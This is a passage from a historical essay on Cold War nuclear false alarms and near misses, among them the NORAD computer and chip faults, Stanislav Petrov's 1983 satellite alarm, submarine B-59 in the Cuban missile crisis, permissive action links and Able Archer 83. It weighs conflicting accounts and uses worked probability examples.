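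The false alarm occurred because test software had moved "inexplicably" into the live warning display, not because someone had loaded the wrong training tape, as newspapers reported. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and four months after the accident he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD had asked for a separate testing computer before the accident, but officials had refused for "lack of funds". They approved a separate test centre afterwards, and Hart and Goldwater noted that the approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

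The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not known about it at the time. The administration replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply gratuitously insulting. He also disliked his colleagues' "complacency" about false alerts, which he said were "not a rare occurrence".

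### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In the early summer of 1980, a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so the messages could show 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

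The chip was in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages after the computers had finished their analysis. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual, so its officers could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

A brief warning came on 28 May, when 2,020 missiles appeared at SAC for six seconds and 9,000 at the reserve centre in Maryland. Nobody alerted any forces, though NORAD began an inquiry. Six days later the fault returned and lasted. Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) pieces together the night of 3 June from official records that do not always agree:

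| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything; SAC then has the engines shut down but keeps the crews aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
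| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:49 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack |
| 2:57–2:58 | The conference ends, and then SAC's alert |

At one point during the conference, a display showed 220 ICBMs that had all landed already.

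Air Force personnel told the senators that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different posts had different numbers. The last two signs were absent in November 1979, when all the screens showed the same realistic attack, so the June fault was easier to recognise.

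It still took more than half an hour to end the alarm. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the duty officer had called the threat assessment conference "as a way of terminating the incident". Podvig finds this far too generous, since NORAD had already judged the information false nine minutes earlier. The conference also automatically triggered other actions, including the take-off of the Pacific Command's aircraft, which flew for several hours after everyone knew there was no attack. Podvig's explanation is that the officers' checklists covered how to respond to an attack but not what to do about a display they did not trust.

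The fault recurred on 6 June, after NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce it. NORAD had also installed a program to catch the fault, but the program missed it. This time SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's six missiles and the reserve centre's 2,020. NORAD rejected the warning within about four minutes, but SAC's crews had already started their engines again, and SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes. Starting bomber engines on a doubtful warning is reasonable because crews can stop them again, but it is much harder to defend when the warning comes from a computer that had produced the same false alarm three days earlier and that engineers were trying to make fail.

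Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war. The evidence supports them on that point. No SAC bomber taxied or took off, no missile attack conference met, and many more decisions would have been needed between starting engines and launching an attack. But in a private memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (1980), Secretary of Defense Brown called the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might one day lead someone to ignore a real one.

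The alarm was also more frightening to people outside the command posts. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. In a second call, he raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Brzezinski had let his wife sleep, expecting everyone to be dead within half an hour. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the calls in November 1979, while Kimball places them on 3 June 1980. June fits better because the alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. and 2,200 is the kind of number the chip produced. If so, Brzezinski, who had only the number to go on, was preparing to wake the president over a warning that officers with a blank sensor display in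 front of them had already recognised as false.

NORAD then changed its filler messages so that they no longer resembled an attack warning, and gave its officers a display of what they were sending. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the crews at any indication of attack, but under most conditions now had to check NORAD's figures against the direct sensor data first. These changes were sensible, but engineers never fully explained the fault. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again, and Podvig points out that stray twos do not explain displays of six or 9,000 missiles. In 1985 the GAO, Congress's auditing office, reported that NORAD had addressed the known problems but that false events "have not stopped".

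### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

The first Soviet warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), went into service in late 1982 before they were fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov worked mainly on their software but also took shifts in the bunker near Moscow where officers checked the satellites' reports. He was in charge there when a siren went off shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Intel Today's *On This Day — Stanislav Petrov Saves the World from Nuclear War* (2025) quotes him recalling that he sat for a few seconds staring at a red screen with the word "LAUNCH" on it. The computer reported one American missile, then another, and eventually five.

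Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the positions of the satellite and the sun at the time. The satellite was watching the missile fields in Montana at a very shallow angle. Its designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the ground, making a missile's hot exhaust easier to detect. But that night the sun, the missile fields and the satellite lined up. High clouds, above much of the absorbing air, could then have reflected flashes of infrared sunlight straight into the sensor. The computer would have counted another launch each time another cloud caught the sun.

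Forden and colleagues call this reconstruction a guess, but it fits what Soviet engineers did next. The following year they apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so they could watch the same missile fields from two angles, at least one of which would be free of reflections.

Petrov did not know about the clouds. He believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, as Physics Today notes, and the ground radars showed nothing when the missiles should have come into view. The radar evidence was the strongest, but the radars would have picked up the missiles about a quarter of an hour after the satellites did. Until then, their screens would have been empty whether the attack was real or not.

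Accounts differ on several parts of the story for which Petrov's admirers credit him with saving the world. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", but in other accounts he telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false. The difference matters because the computer may have sent the warning to the General Staff automatically. Petrov recalled calls asking him for more information, which suggests that it did. If so, he could not have stopped the alarm by keeping quiet, and his useful contribution was judging it to be false.

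Petrov's report alone could not have launched a strike. He had no missiles under his command, and the early-warning forces, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, all above him, would also have assessed the warning. Opinions differ on what Soviet leaders would have done if he had confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, thought they would have retaliated because they had only a couple of minutes to decide. Others think Soviet forces were organised to absorb an attack and strike back afterwards. They argue that a satellite warning would have led at most to a preliminary order to ready the forces, and that the leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching.

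Too little is known about Soviet launch procedures to settle whether Petrov prevented a nuclear launch. He was one safeguard among several, and the others might well have held. But he couldn't count on that, and he correctly reported a false alarm at a time when his superiors had reasons to believe an attack was real. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov was then investigated, and he believed the investigators were looking for a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit the satellites' flaws.

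### Why tension makes a false alarm more persuasive

How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on how good the sensor is and how likely an attack was before the alarm. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour in every 1,000. Suppose also that in quiet times the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million. Over a million quiet hours, we'd expect one real attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is only about 0.1%.

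Now suppose that a severe crisis has raised the chance of an attack in a given hour to one in 100. Over 100,000 such hours there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990. The other 99,000 hours would produce 99 false alarms. About 91% of the alarms (990 of 1,089) would therefore be real. The sensor is no more accurate than before and its screen looks the same, but the officer would now judge an alarm to be probably real instead of almost certainly false, entirely because he already thought an attack was more likely.

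Suppose a second sensor is as accurate as the first, fails independently of it, and detects nothing. It would miss about ten of the 990 real attacks and correctly detect nothing in nearly all of the 99 false alarms. About ten of the roughly 110 cases in which it detects nothing would therefore be real attacks, so the chance of an attack falls from 91% to about 9%.

| Chance of attack beforehand | After one alarm | If the second sensor detects nothing | If the second sensor also gives an alarm |
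|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 0.001% | 50% |
| One in 100 | 91% | 9% | 99.99% |

Checking an alarm against a second sensor is valuable, but it does not remove the effect of tension. In the crisis, the officer still faces a 9% chance of attack after the second sensor has contradicted the first. In quiet times, the chance is about ninety times smaller even without a second sensor.

The arithmetic also depends heavily on the checks being independent. In June 1980 one faulty chip caused three command posts to display incoming missiles, so the three displays did not confirm one another. The satellites and radars were a real check because their data reached the officers by another route. Scott Sagan argued that these alarms might have turned out worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, because the sensors would then have detected real launches. The training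 launch of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed.

Petrov and Slemon correctly judged their alarms to be false partly by reasoning about the enemy. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and Slemon doubted that the Soviet Union would attack New York while Khrushchev was there. Such reasoning can offset the effect of tension, but it depends on the officer being right about the enemy's plans. Petrov's reasoning would have misled him if the United States had chosen to begin with a small strike, for instance on the Soviet leadership.

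None of the four alarms came at the height of a crisis like Cuba. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism about the November 1979 alarm to low tension between the two countries. That overstates how good relations were, and by June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. Still, neither government expected war in the week of the November alarm, and American officers had good reason to suspect a computer fault first.

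In a crisis, the precautions that follow a false alarm can raise the other side's fears. If Soviet officers had detected American bombers starting their engines or a command aircraft taking off, they would have had some reason to think an attack more likely, and so to trust their own next alarm. In June 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether such a "chain reaction" was possible. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed defense official would not rule it out and replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

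## Crews able to fire without orders

A government can forbid its crews to fire a nuclear weapon without an order, or it can make firing impossible without a code that only the government can send. For much of the Cold War, crews on both sides had everything they needed to fire their weapons, and only rules, training and the other people present could stop them from firing without authorisation.

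Crews could fire without orders partly because coded locks for nuclear weapons did not exist until the early 1960s. Military planners also argued against the locks because a surprise attack might kill the president or cut communications with Washington, and crews could not then use a weapon that needed a code from their superiors.

The same fear led presidents to hand over some of their authority in advance. President Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons in air defence in 1956, and by the end of 1959 he had given a few senior commanders written authority to retaliate with them on their own. It applied if the United States or its forces were attacked and there was no time to consult the president or no way to reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned the new president that a commander who faced a large Soviet action and could not reach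 Washington might start a nuclear war by himself. Kennedy left the arrangement in place, and President Johnson revised it in 1964.

Advance delegation gave an enemy less reason to target the president. But a commander couldn't easily tell a destroyed headquarters from a broken telephone line, so a communications failure during a real or apparent attack could give him the authority to use nuclear weapons. The delegation went to generals and admirals. Pilots and submarine captains had no such broad authority, but some had the physical means to fire.

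### Nuclear-armed fighters

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to protect the U-2 that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Because of the alert, the single-seat fighters carried nuclear-armed Falcon air-to-air missiles. A pilot could fire one by pressing a few buttons, according to the historian Michael Dobbs, whom Lewis and colleagues cite. Scott Sagan concluded that the only control left was the pilot's discipline. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not know that the fighters carried nuclear missiles, according to a press report on the National Security Archive's website.

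Two nights earlier, pilots in Wisconsin had prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors because they thought war had begun. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a black bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which also went to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the klaxon for a Soviet attack instead. The pilots there, "fully thinking an attack occurred, started their engines", Sagan says in Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*. One of them, Dan Barry, remembers it as "serious business" in MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII*. A commander at Volk Field then telephoned Duluth, and the interceptors stayed on the ground. Some retellings add that an officer raced onto the runway in a car, flashing his lights.

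An air-to-air missile can't start a war by itself, and the pilots would have found no Soviet bombers. But they might have encountered American bombers, since SAC was keeping dozens of them armed and in the air that week. A pilot who believed war had begun would have had to identify an unknown aircraft at night, with a nuclear missile under his own control.

### The hunt for submarine B-59

The best-known crew with the means to fire was aboard B-59, one of four Soviet diesel submarines that left the Kola Bay in the Arctic for Cuba on 1 October 1962. Each carried a newly issued torpedo with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Lewis and colleagues write that each submarine had three such torpedoes, but a Soviet planning report from that September, posted by the National Security Archive, allots one to each. The crews of the American ships hunting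 the submarines did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

The submarines were not designed for warm seas. The batteries that drove them underwater needed cold water around the hull for cooling. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, explains that the sea near Cuba was about twenty degrees Celsius warmer than in their home waters, so the crews had to charge the batteries more slowly. The batteries charged fastest on the surface, where aircraft could find the submarines.

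The submarines had poor contact with Moscow. The navy broadcast to them at midnight Moscow time, which was four in the afternoon near Cuba, so a captain who wanted his messages had to raise an antenna in daylight. At least one captain asked for a different hour and did not get it. Another boat, B-36, needed 48 attempts to get one report through. The crews relied largely on American radio stations for news of the crisis.

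Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard B-59 as a second senior officer alongside its captain, Valentin Savitsky. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, Arkhipov recalled temperatures of 50°C in the compartments and more than 60°C near the diesels. Drinking water was short, and sailors fainted, rested and went back on watch.

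The State Department had sent Moscow a notice explaining how US ships would order a submarine to surface. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", and a submarine that heard them should surface heading east. It is unclear whether this notice reached the submarines. Their commanders said in interviews decades later that it never did. Drent writes that B-59 had received it by radio, but the report of that broadcast comes from Peter Huchthausen's *October Fury*, a book that Drent himself criticises for imagined dialogue and far-fetched stories.

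Even a captain who had read the notice might have doubted it on 27 October. Aircraft, helicopters and then three destroyers kept B-59 underwater for much of the day and dropped charges around it. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, said in 2002 that his crew resented having to use practice charges, which only made a loud bang. They packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes so that the grenades would sink before exploding beside the hull. Drent notes that the practice charges held about as much explosive as a grenade and that the US Navy used both in exercises with its own submarines. Unlike the American submariners, who knew they were in an exercise, Savitsky did not know whether he was in a war.

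### What Savitsky is said to have ordered

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept group on B-59, gave the account that made the episode famous. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes men falling "like dominoes" in the bad air over about four hours. After an explosion stronger than the rest, Savitsky, who could not reach the General Staff, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. Savitsky shouted, "Maybe the war has already started up there," and promised to sink the American ships even if the crew died. He calmed down after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and brought the boat to the surface.

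Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another of the four submarines, gave a different account in 2012, in which the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced that night. Two members of B-59's crew, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, have also left accounts. Peace News, a campaign newspaper, summarises these from the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*.

| Witness | Where he was | What he describes | Why nothing was fired |
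|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard B-59, below | Savitsky orders the torpedo readied while the boat is submerged | Savitsky masters his anger after talking to Arkhipov and Maslennikov |
| Ketov | Aboard another submarine | On the surface, Savitsky takes American aircraft for attackers and calls for a dive and the nuclear torpedo | A signalling officer blocks the stairway, and Arkhipov sees that the Americans are signalling |
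| Leonenko and Mikhailov | Aboard B-59, below | An order while submerged; Leonenko also tells of one on the surface | Savitsky changes his mind the first time; the second time is much as in Ketov's version |
| Arkhipov | On the bridge with Savitsky | Searchlights blind the captain, who cannot give any orders | Savitsky's sight returns, and he sees that the gunfire is passing alongside |

Of these men, only Arkhipov saw what happened on the bridge, but he revealed the least. He never mentioned the nuclear torpedo directly or claimed any credit. He said the captain might have dived by instinct after the first burst of gunfire, and once underwater nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them. "That is war," he said. He was angry that a newspaper had published the story in 1995, and the National Security Archive considers his talk an attempt to give the official version.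 The commanders' draft report of December 1962, which Arkhipov probably wrote, leaves out the incident.

Savitsky may have given two orders, one underwater and one on the surface, which is the simplest way to reconcile the other accounts. But the men were recalling a single night many years later, and those who spoke last had had time to read or hear Orlov's version. The accounts also disagree about how far the second order got. The National Security Archive reports that it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, but in the Peace News summary the crew had to close the torpedo tube doors afterwards.

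The gunfire is in doubt too. Arkhipov counted more than 300 shells. Drent objects that the Navy's Tracker aircraft carried no guns, but Arkhipov also saw Neptunes, a different type, and in Leonenko's account a Neptune fired. Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the destroyer *Cony*, remembered a Neptune dropping flares to light its photographs. The flares could have looked like an attack to someone on a dark bridge. Slaughter's captain had him send an apology by flashing light, which was probably the message Arkhipov saw.

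There is fairly good evidence that Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready at least once and that Arkhipov helped to calm him, but it is much less certain how close the crew came to firing it. The popular version, in which three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused, goes beyond the evidence. Orlov describes a consultation but no vote. Svetlana Savranskaya, the Archive's specialist on Russian records, says, however, that two other officers would have had to confirm an order to fire, so Savitsky could not have acted alone within the rules.

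### What the orders allowed

Historians do not agree on what the captains' orders were. Arkhipov quoted the written instructions, which allowed conventional weapons on the orders of the navy's commander-in-chief or in response to an armed attack, but he quoted no rule for the nuclear torpedo. The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who interviewed seventeen veterans, wrote that firing it required a special order from the minister of defence. Ketov, cited by Lewis and colleagues, recalled much looser terms, under which a captain could use the nuclear torpedo if depth charges broke open his hull, if he came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow told him to.

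Both versions could be accurate if the captains received a strict written rule along with looser spoken advice. The National Security Archive describes the permission to fire after a hit on the hull as an oral instruction, and Huchthausen also reports a difference between what the captains heard and what they later read. A captain under attack would have had to choose which to follow. Under the rules Ketov described, Savitsky's belief that he was under fire on the surface would have made a launch permissible, so it would have been inadvertent but not unauthorised. Under the rules Mozgovoi described, it would have been both inadvertent and unauthorised.

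The consent rule also varied between submarines. On the other three, the captain needed only his political officer to agree, according to Lewis and colleagues. On B-59, Arkhipov also had to agree because he happened to be aboard. On B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered torpedoes readied mainly for show, because he feared that his political officer, who was supposed to be a check on him, would report him for hesitating.

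American crews made similar mistakes. While the destroyer *Blandy* was hunting B-130, its sonar operators took the submarine's decoys for torpedoes and its captain prepared to fire, according to Drent, citing Huchthausen, who served aboard the destroyer. *Blandy*'s weapons were conventional, but the submarine might have replied with a nuclear one. Soviet files on the operation remain closed, and Savitsky had died by the time of the 1997 conference.

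### The disputed Okinawa order

In 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a claim by John Bordne, a former missile technician on Okinawa, that American crews there had received an order to launch nuclear cruise missiles in the early hours of 28 October 1962. Bordne said the codes in the message matched those the crews held, but Captain William Bassett, the senior officer on his shift, was suspicious because the alert level had not gone up to DEFCON 1 and most of the targets on his crew's list were outside the Soviet Union. In Bordne's account, Bassett had two armed airmen sent to stop a lieutenant at another site who wanted to launch, then queried the order, and headquarters cancelled it.

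Other veterans of the unit told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that no such incident had happened. One other veteran reportedly supported Bordne, but anonymously. Bassett had died in 2011, and no known document records the order or an inquiry into it. Bordne said the crews were at DEFCON 2, but only SAC is known to have reached that level, and the Okinawa missiles did not belong to SAC.

The Air Force could have kept a mistaken launch order quiet out of embarrassment, so the lack of records does not disprove the story. But the story rests on one named witness, and his colleagues contradict him, so the evidence is too weak to count it as a near miss.

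### Coded locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority. Early PALs were combination locks that interrupted the arming circuit. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong guesses.

The United States developed locks for its nuclear weapons because of concern about those stationed with its allies. In late 1960, members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft that were ready to take off, sometimes with only one American sentry guarding them. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The locks spread through the forces in Europe during the 1960s and reached Strategic Air Command's bombers in the 1970s.

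A lock guards only against unauthorised use, whether by a thief, an ally acting alone or a crew without orders. Its protection also depends on who has the codes. If officials give a general the codes in advance so that he can retaliate after Washington is destroyed, the lock can stop his subordinates from firing without orders, but it cannot stop him from doing so.

If the torpedo on B-59 had needed a code from Moscow, Savitsky could not have fired it whether or not war had begun, because he had no contact with Moscow. The lock would have put the always/never balance entirely on the side of "never". Such locks are most likely to prevent a crew from firing in a real war where radio contact is worst.

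The US Navy argued against locks on its ballistic missile submarines because they existed to retaliate after an attack that might have destroyed the transmitters needed to send the unlocking codes. It also pointed out that thieves could hardly board a submarine at sea and that a launch needed several members of the crew to cooperate. These are reasonable points, although requiring several people to cooperate guards against one rogue officer, not against a crew that shares a mistaken belief. The submarines went without locks until 1997, when they received a safe that holds a key and opens only with a code from the launch order, rather than a lock on each warhead.

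The Minuteman missiles had locks much earlier, but whether those locks did anything is disputed. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that SAC had set the unlocking code to eight zeros and kept it that way until 1977, because it was more worried about delay than about unauthorised launches. He recalled that one step on his checklist was to make sure the dials still showed only zeros. Robert McNamara, who had pressed for the locks as defense secretary, told Blair he had known nothing about the zeros. The Air Force denied the claim in 2014, saying nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

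Blair had served as a missile launch officer, and his memory of the checklist is specific. The Air Force's denial is just as definite, but it came decades later and without the checklists or code records that could settle the matter. If Blair was right, crews did not need to receive an unlock code from higher command, but a launch still required two officers in one capsule to turn their keys together, and normally a second crew in another capsule to do the same.

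## Exercises and flights mistaken for an attack

During the Cold War, both sides routinely flew spy planes, test-fired missiles and rehearsed nuclear war. Some of this looked like preparation for an attack, and if the other side mistook it for that, it might have responded with its own preparations or even a strike. Coded locks and second sensors are little help against this kind of mistake, because the activity is real and only its purpose is misread.

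Exercises are especially hard to judge because a realistic one looks like preparation for an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that headquarters would send a certain kind of message before nine out of ten attacks and during nine out of ten exercises. An observer who intercepted the message would learn nothing about which was happening. He would have to rely on what he already believed about the other side's intentions, and in a tense year he might believe the worst.

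Soviet officers had particular reasons to be suspicious of exercises. Their own war plans called for using exercises to hide mobilisation, and in 1968 the Soviet Union had moved troops into Czechoslovakia under cover of exercises by the Warsaw Pact, its alliance with the communist states of eastern Europe. The senior commanders of the early 1980s had also lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941.

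### Two routine missions during the Cuban missile crisis

At midnight Alaskan time on 27 October 1962, Captain Charles Maultsby took off in a U-2 from Eielson Air Force Base to collect air samples near the North Pole. The Air Force used such samples to monitor Soviet nuclear tests and continued the flights during the Cuban missile crisis. The northern lights blinded Maultsby, making it hard to check his course against the stars. At noon in Washington, when he should have been landing in Alaska, he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka peninsula.

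The journalist Michael Dobbs found records of the flight, which the National Security Archive (2008) has published. Soviet MiG fighters took off from two bases but failed to shoot down the U-2. Americans followed the chase by intercepting Soviet air defence communications, but they could not tell Maultsby what they knew because the eavesdropping was secret. Navigators instead told him to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip. He ran out of fuel on the way out of Soviet airspace and glided to an airstrip on the Alaskan coast. The nuclear-armed F-102 fighters had taken off to guide him home and keep the MiGs out of American airspace.

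Defense Secretary Robert McNamara learned that the U-2 was missing at 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it had entered Soviet airspace. He told Kennedy four minutes later. An Air Force general later remembered McNamara shouting that this meant war and that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the hotline did not exist until after the crisis. McNamara ordered back a second U-2 that had already set off for the Pole and cancelled the remaining flights.

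Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the intruding U-2 could easily have been mistaken "for a nuclear bomber, which might push us to a fateful step". He may have seen a real danger or only a useful complaint, but his letter isn't evidence that any Soviet officer took the U-2 for a bomber, and a nuclear attack was unlikely to begin with a single aircraft. A fight between the American F-102s and the Soviet MiGs was a more realistic danger. The F-102s carried nuclear missiles, so if they had met the MiGs, Soviet commanders might have seen a nuclear explosion near their border on the tensest day of the crisis.

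A day earlier, the Air Force had test-fired an Atlas ICBM from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The missile was ready for its test when the alert began, according to a passage from Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Before the launch, SAC took control of the base and fitted nuclear warheads to nine other ICBMs there, according to Inkstick's *How Vandenberg Became a One Stop Shop for Peace Activists*. Apparently nobody thought to cancel the test. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the launch for an attack.

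It is not known whether there was such an observer. The Soviet Union had no warning satellites in 1962, so it would have had to depend on agents or ships to notice the launch, and the episode was probably less dangerous than Maultsby's flight. But the two had a similar cause. Each mission belonged to a programme with its own timetable, and the people managing the crisis weren't thinking about it. Kennedy couldn't hold back operations he didn't know about. Even Maultsby's own commander, Colonel John Des Portes, did not know about the flight to the Pole until SAC headquarters telephoned to ask what he was doing with a plane over Russia.

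### What Able Archer 83 rehearsed

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It was a command-post exercise, so staffs exchanged messages about imaginary forces. The 1983 exercise came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of exercises with real troops.

The historian Simon Miles describes the exercise's scenario in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Proxy wars in the Middle East had drawn in the superpowers, and Soviet troops had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On 4 November the Soviet army crossed into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO replied with chemical weapons and then with a few nuclear strikes on cities in eastern Europe. When these failed to stop the advance, NATO launched an all-out nuclear attack.

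For the 1983 exercise, NATO substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war, according to a March 1984 British intelligence report quoted by the National Security Archive. The imaginary forces also moved from normal readiness to full alert in stages, whereas in earlier years they had been at full alert from the start. Anyone listening in would have heard NATO go through the steps it would take before a real war.

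The exercise also came at a bad time. The United States had invaded Grenada the month before, and its new Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany within weeks. In June, Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor as Soviet leader, had told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that war "could happen through miscalculation". American officials knew that Soviet leaders were nervous, and the National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

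### RYaN and its list of warning signs

The Soviet Union was already looking for signs of a surprise attack. RYaN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack", was a programme in which the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, and its allies in eastern Europe were to collect such signs and analyse them by computer. In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign stations a first list of things to watch for. An East German list from November 1984, which Miles summarises, gives an idea of what they were:

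| Category | Examples of signs |
|---|---|
| Political and military | Unusually full car parks at government buildings; officials abruptly leaving receptions at the same time; protective suits issued to troops |
| Intelligence | Western embassies destroying documents in bulk; tighter travel restrictions on Warsaw Pact diplomats |
| Civil defence | Checks on fallout shelters; large blood drives; museums closing to move their collections |
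| Economic | Large transfers to banks in neutral countries; mass slaughter of livestock |

Each sign has innocent explanations, so the idea was to look for many at once. But the signs aren't independent. A political crisis unrelated to the Soviet Union could fill the car parks, empty the receptions and tighten security at embassies in the same week. Anyone who simply counted the signs would then have treated one cause as several separate pieces of evidence.

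The reporting rules made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. The U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later described a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious.

RYaN's computer model was unfinished in November 1983 and probably did not persuade the Soviet leadership that war was coming. Miles found that Warsaw Pact officials were still arguing over which signs to include and how to weigh them, and did not settle on a final list of 292 items until 1986. The programme belonged to a KGB research institute. A month before Able Archer, its overseer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's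 foreign intelligence, thought the programme a waste of time. The instructions to foreign stations could still have produced frightening telegrams without any computer.

### The Soviet air alert and General Perroots

Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland changed their readiness. The best account is a memorandum that Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots wrote in January 1989, as he retired from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In 1983 he was the chief intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe, at Ramstein in West Germany. The National Security Archive has posted the text.

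On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to staff their command posts around the clock and to arm one squadron in each regiment, ready to attack within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave a jamming device off its aircraft because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that its crews were loading a set of weapons they had never loaded before, which suggested real ammunition for war.

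Perroots read about this on the morning of 5 November in a report from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of the American air forces for real. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because there was too little evidence to justify raising it.

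Perroots did not have all the relevant intelligence. A second report, which the agency issued only in December, described an alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland. Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet Air Forces, had ordered the alert, which "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Soviet units had also stopped flying for about a week, but no one noticed at first because a weekend and the Soviet national holiday on 7 November fell during that time. Two years later Perroots read Gordievsky's claim that analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to start from a NATO alert stage called State Orange, which NATO's forces had been simulating when Minter asked his question.

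Bases across the American command, including Ramstein, were also pretending to arm combat aircraft that week. If Perroots had recommended a precautionary alert, those bases would have begun actually arming them, in view of Soviet units that already had armed aircraft waiting. Each side could then have seen the other's precautions as confirmation that an attack was coming.

The advisory board called Perroots's advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and Perroots himself wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given had he known more. CIA staff who commented on his memorandum worried that another officer in his position might recommend an alert, and they wanted Washington to give commanders better and faster assessments. Such assessments might help, but only if they explained Soviet fears as well as Soviet movements. A report saying only that Soviet crews in Poland were preparing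 nuclear weapons would have been a reason to arm American aircraft too.

### Was there a war scare?

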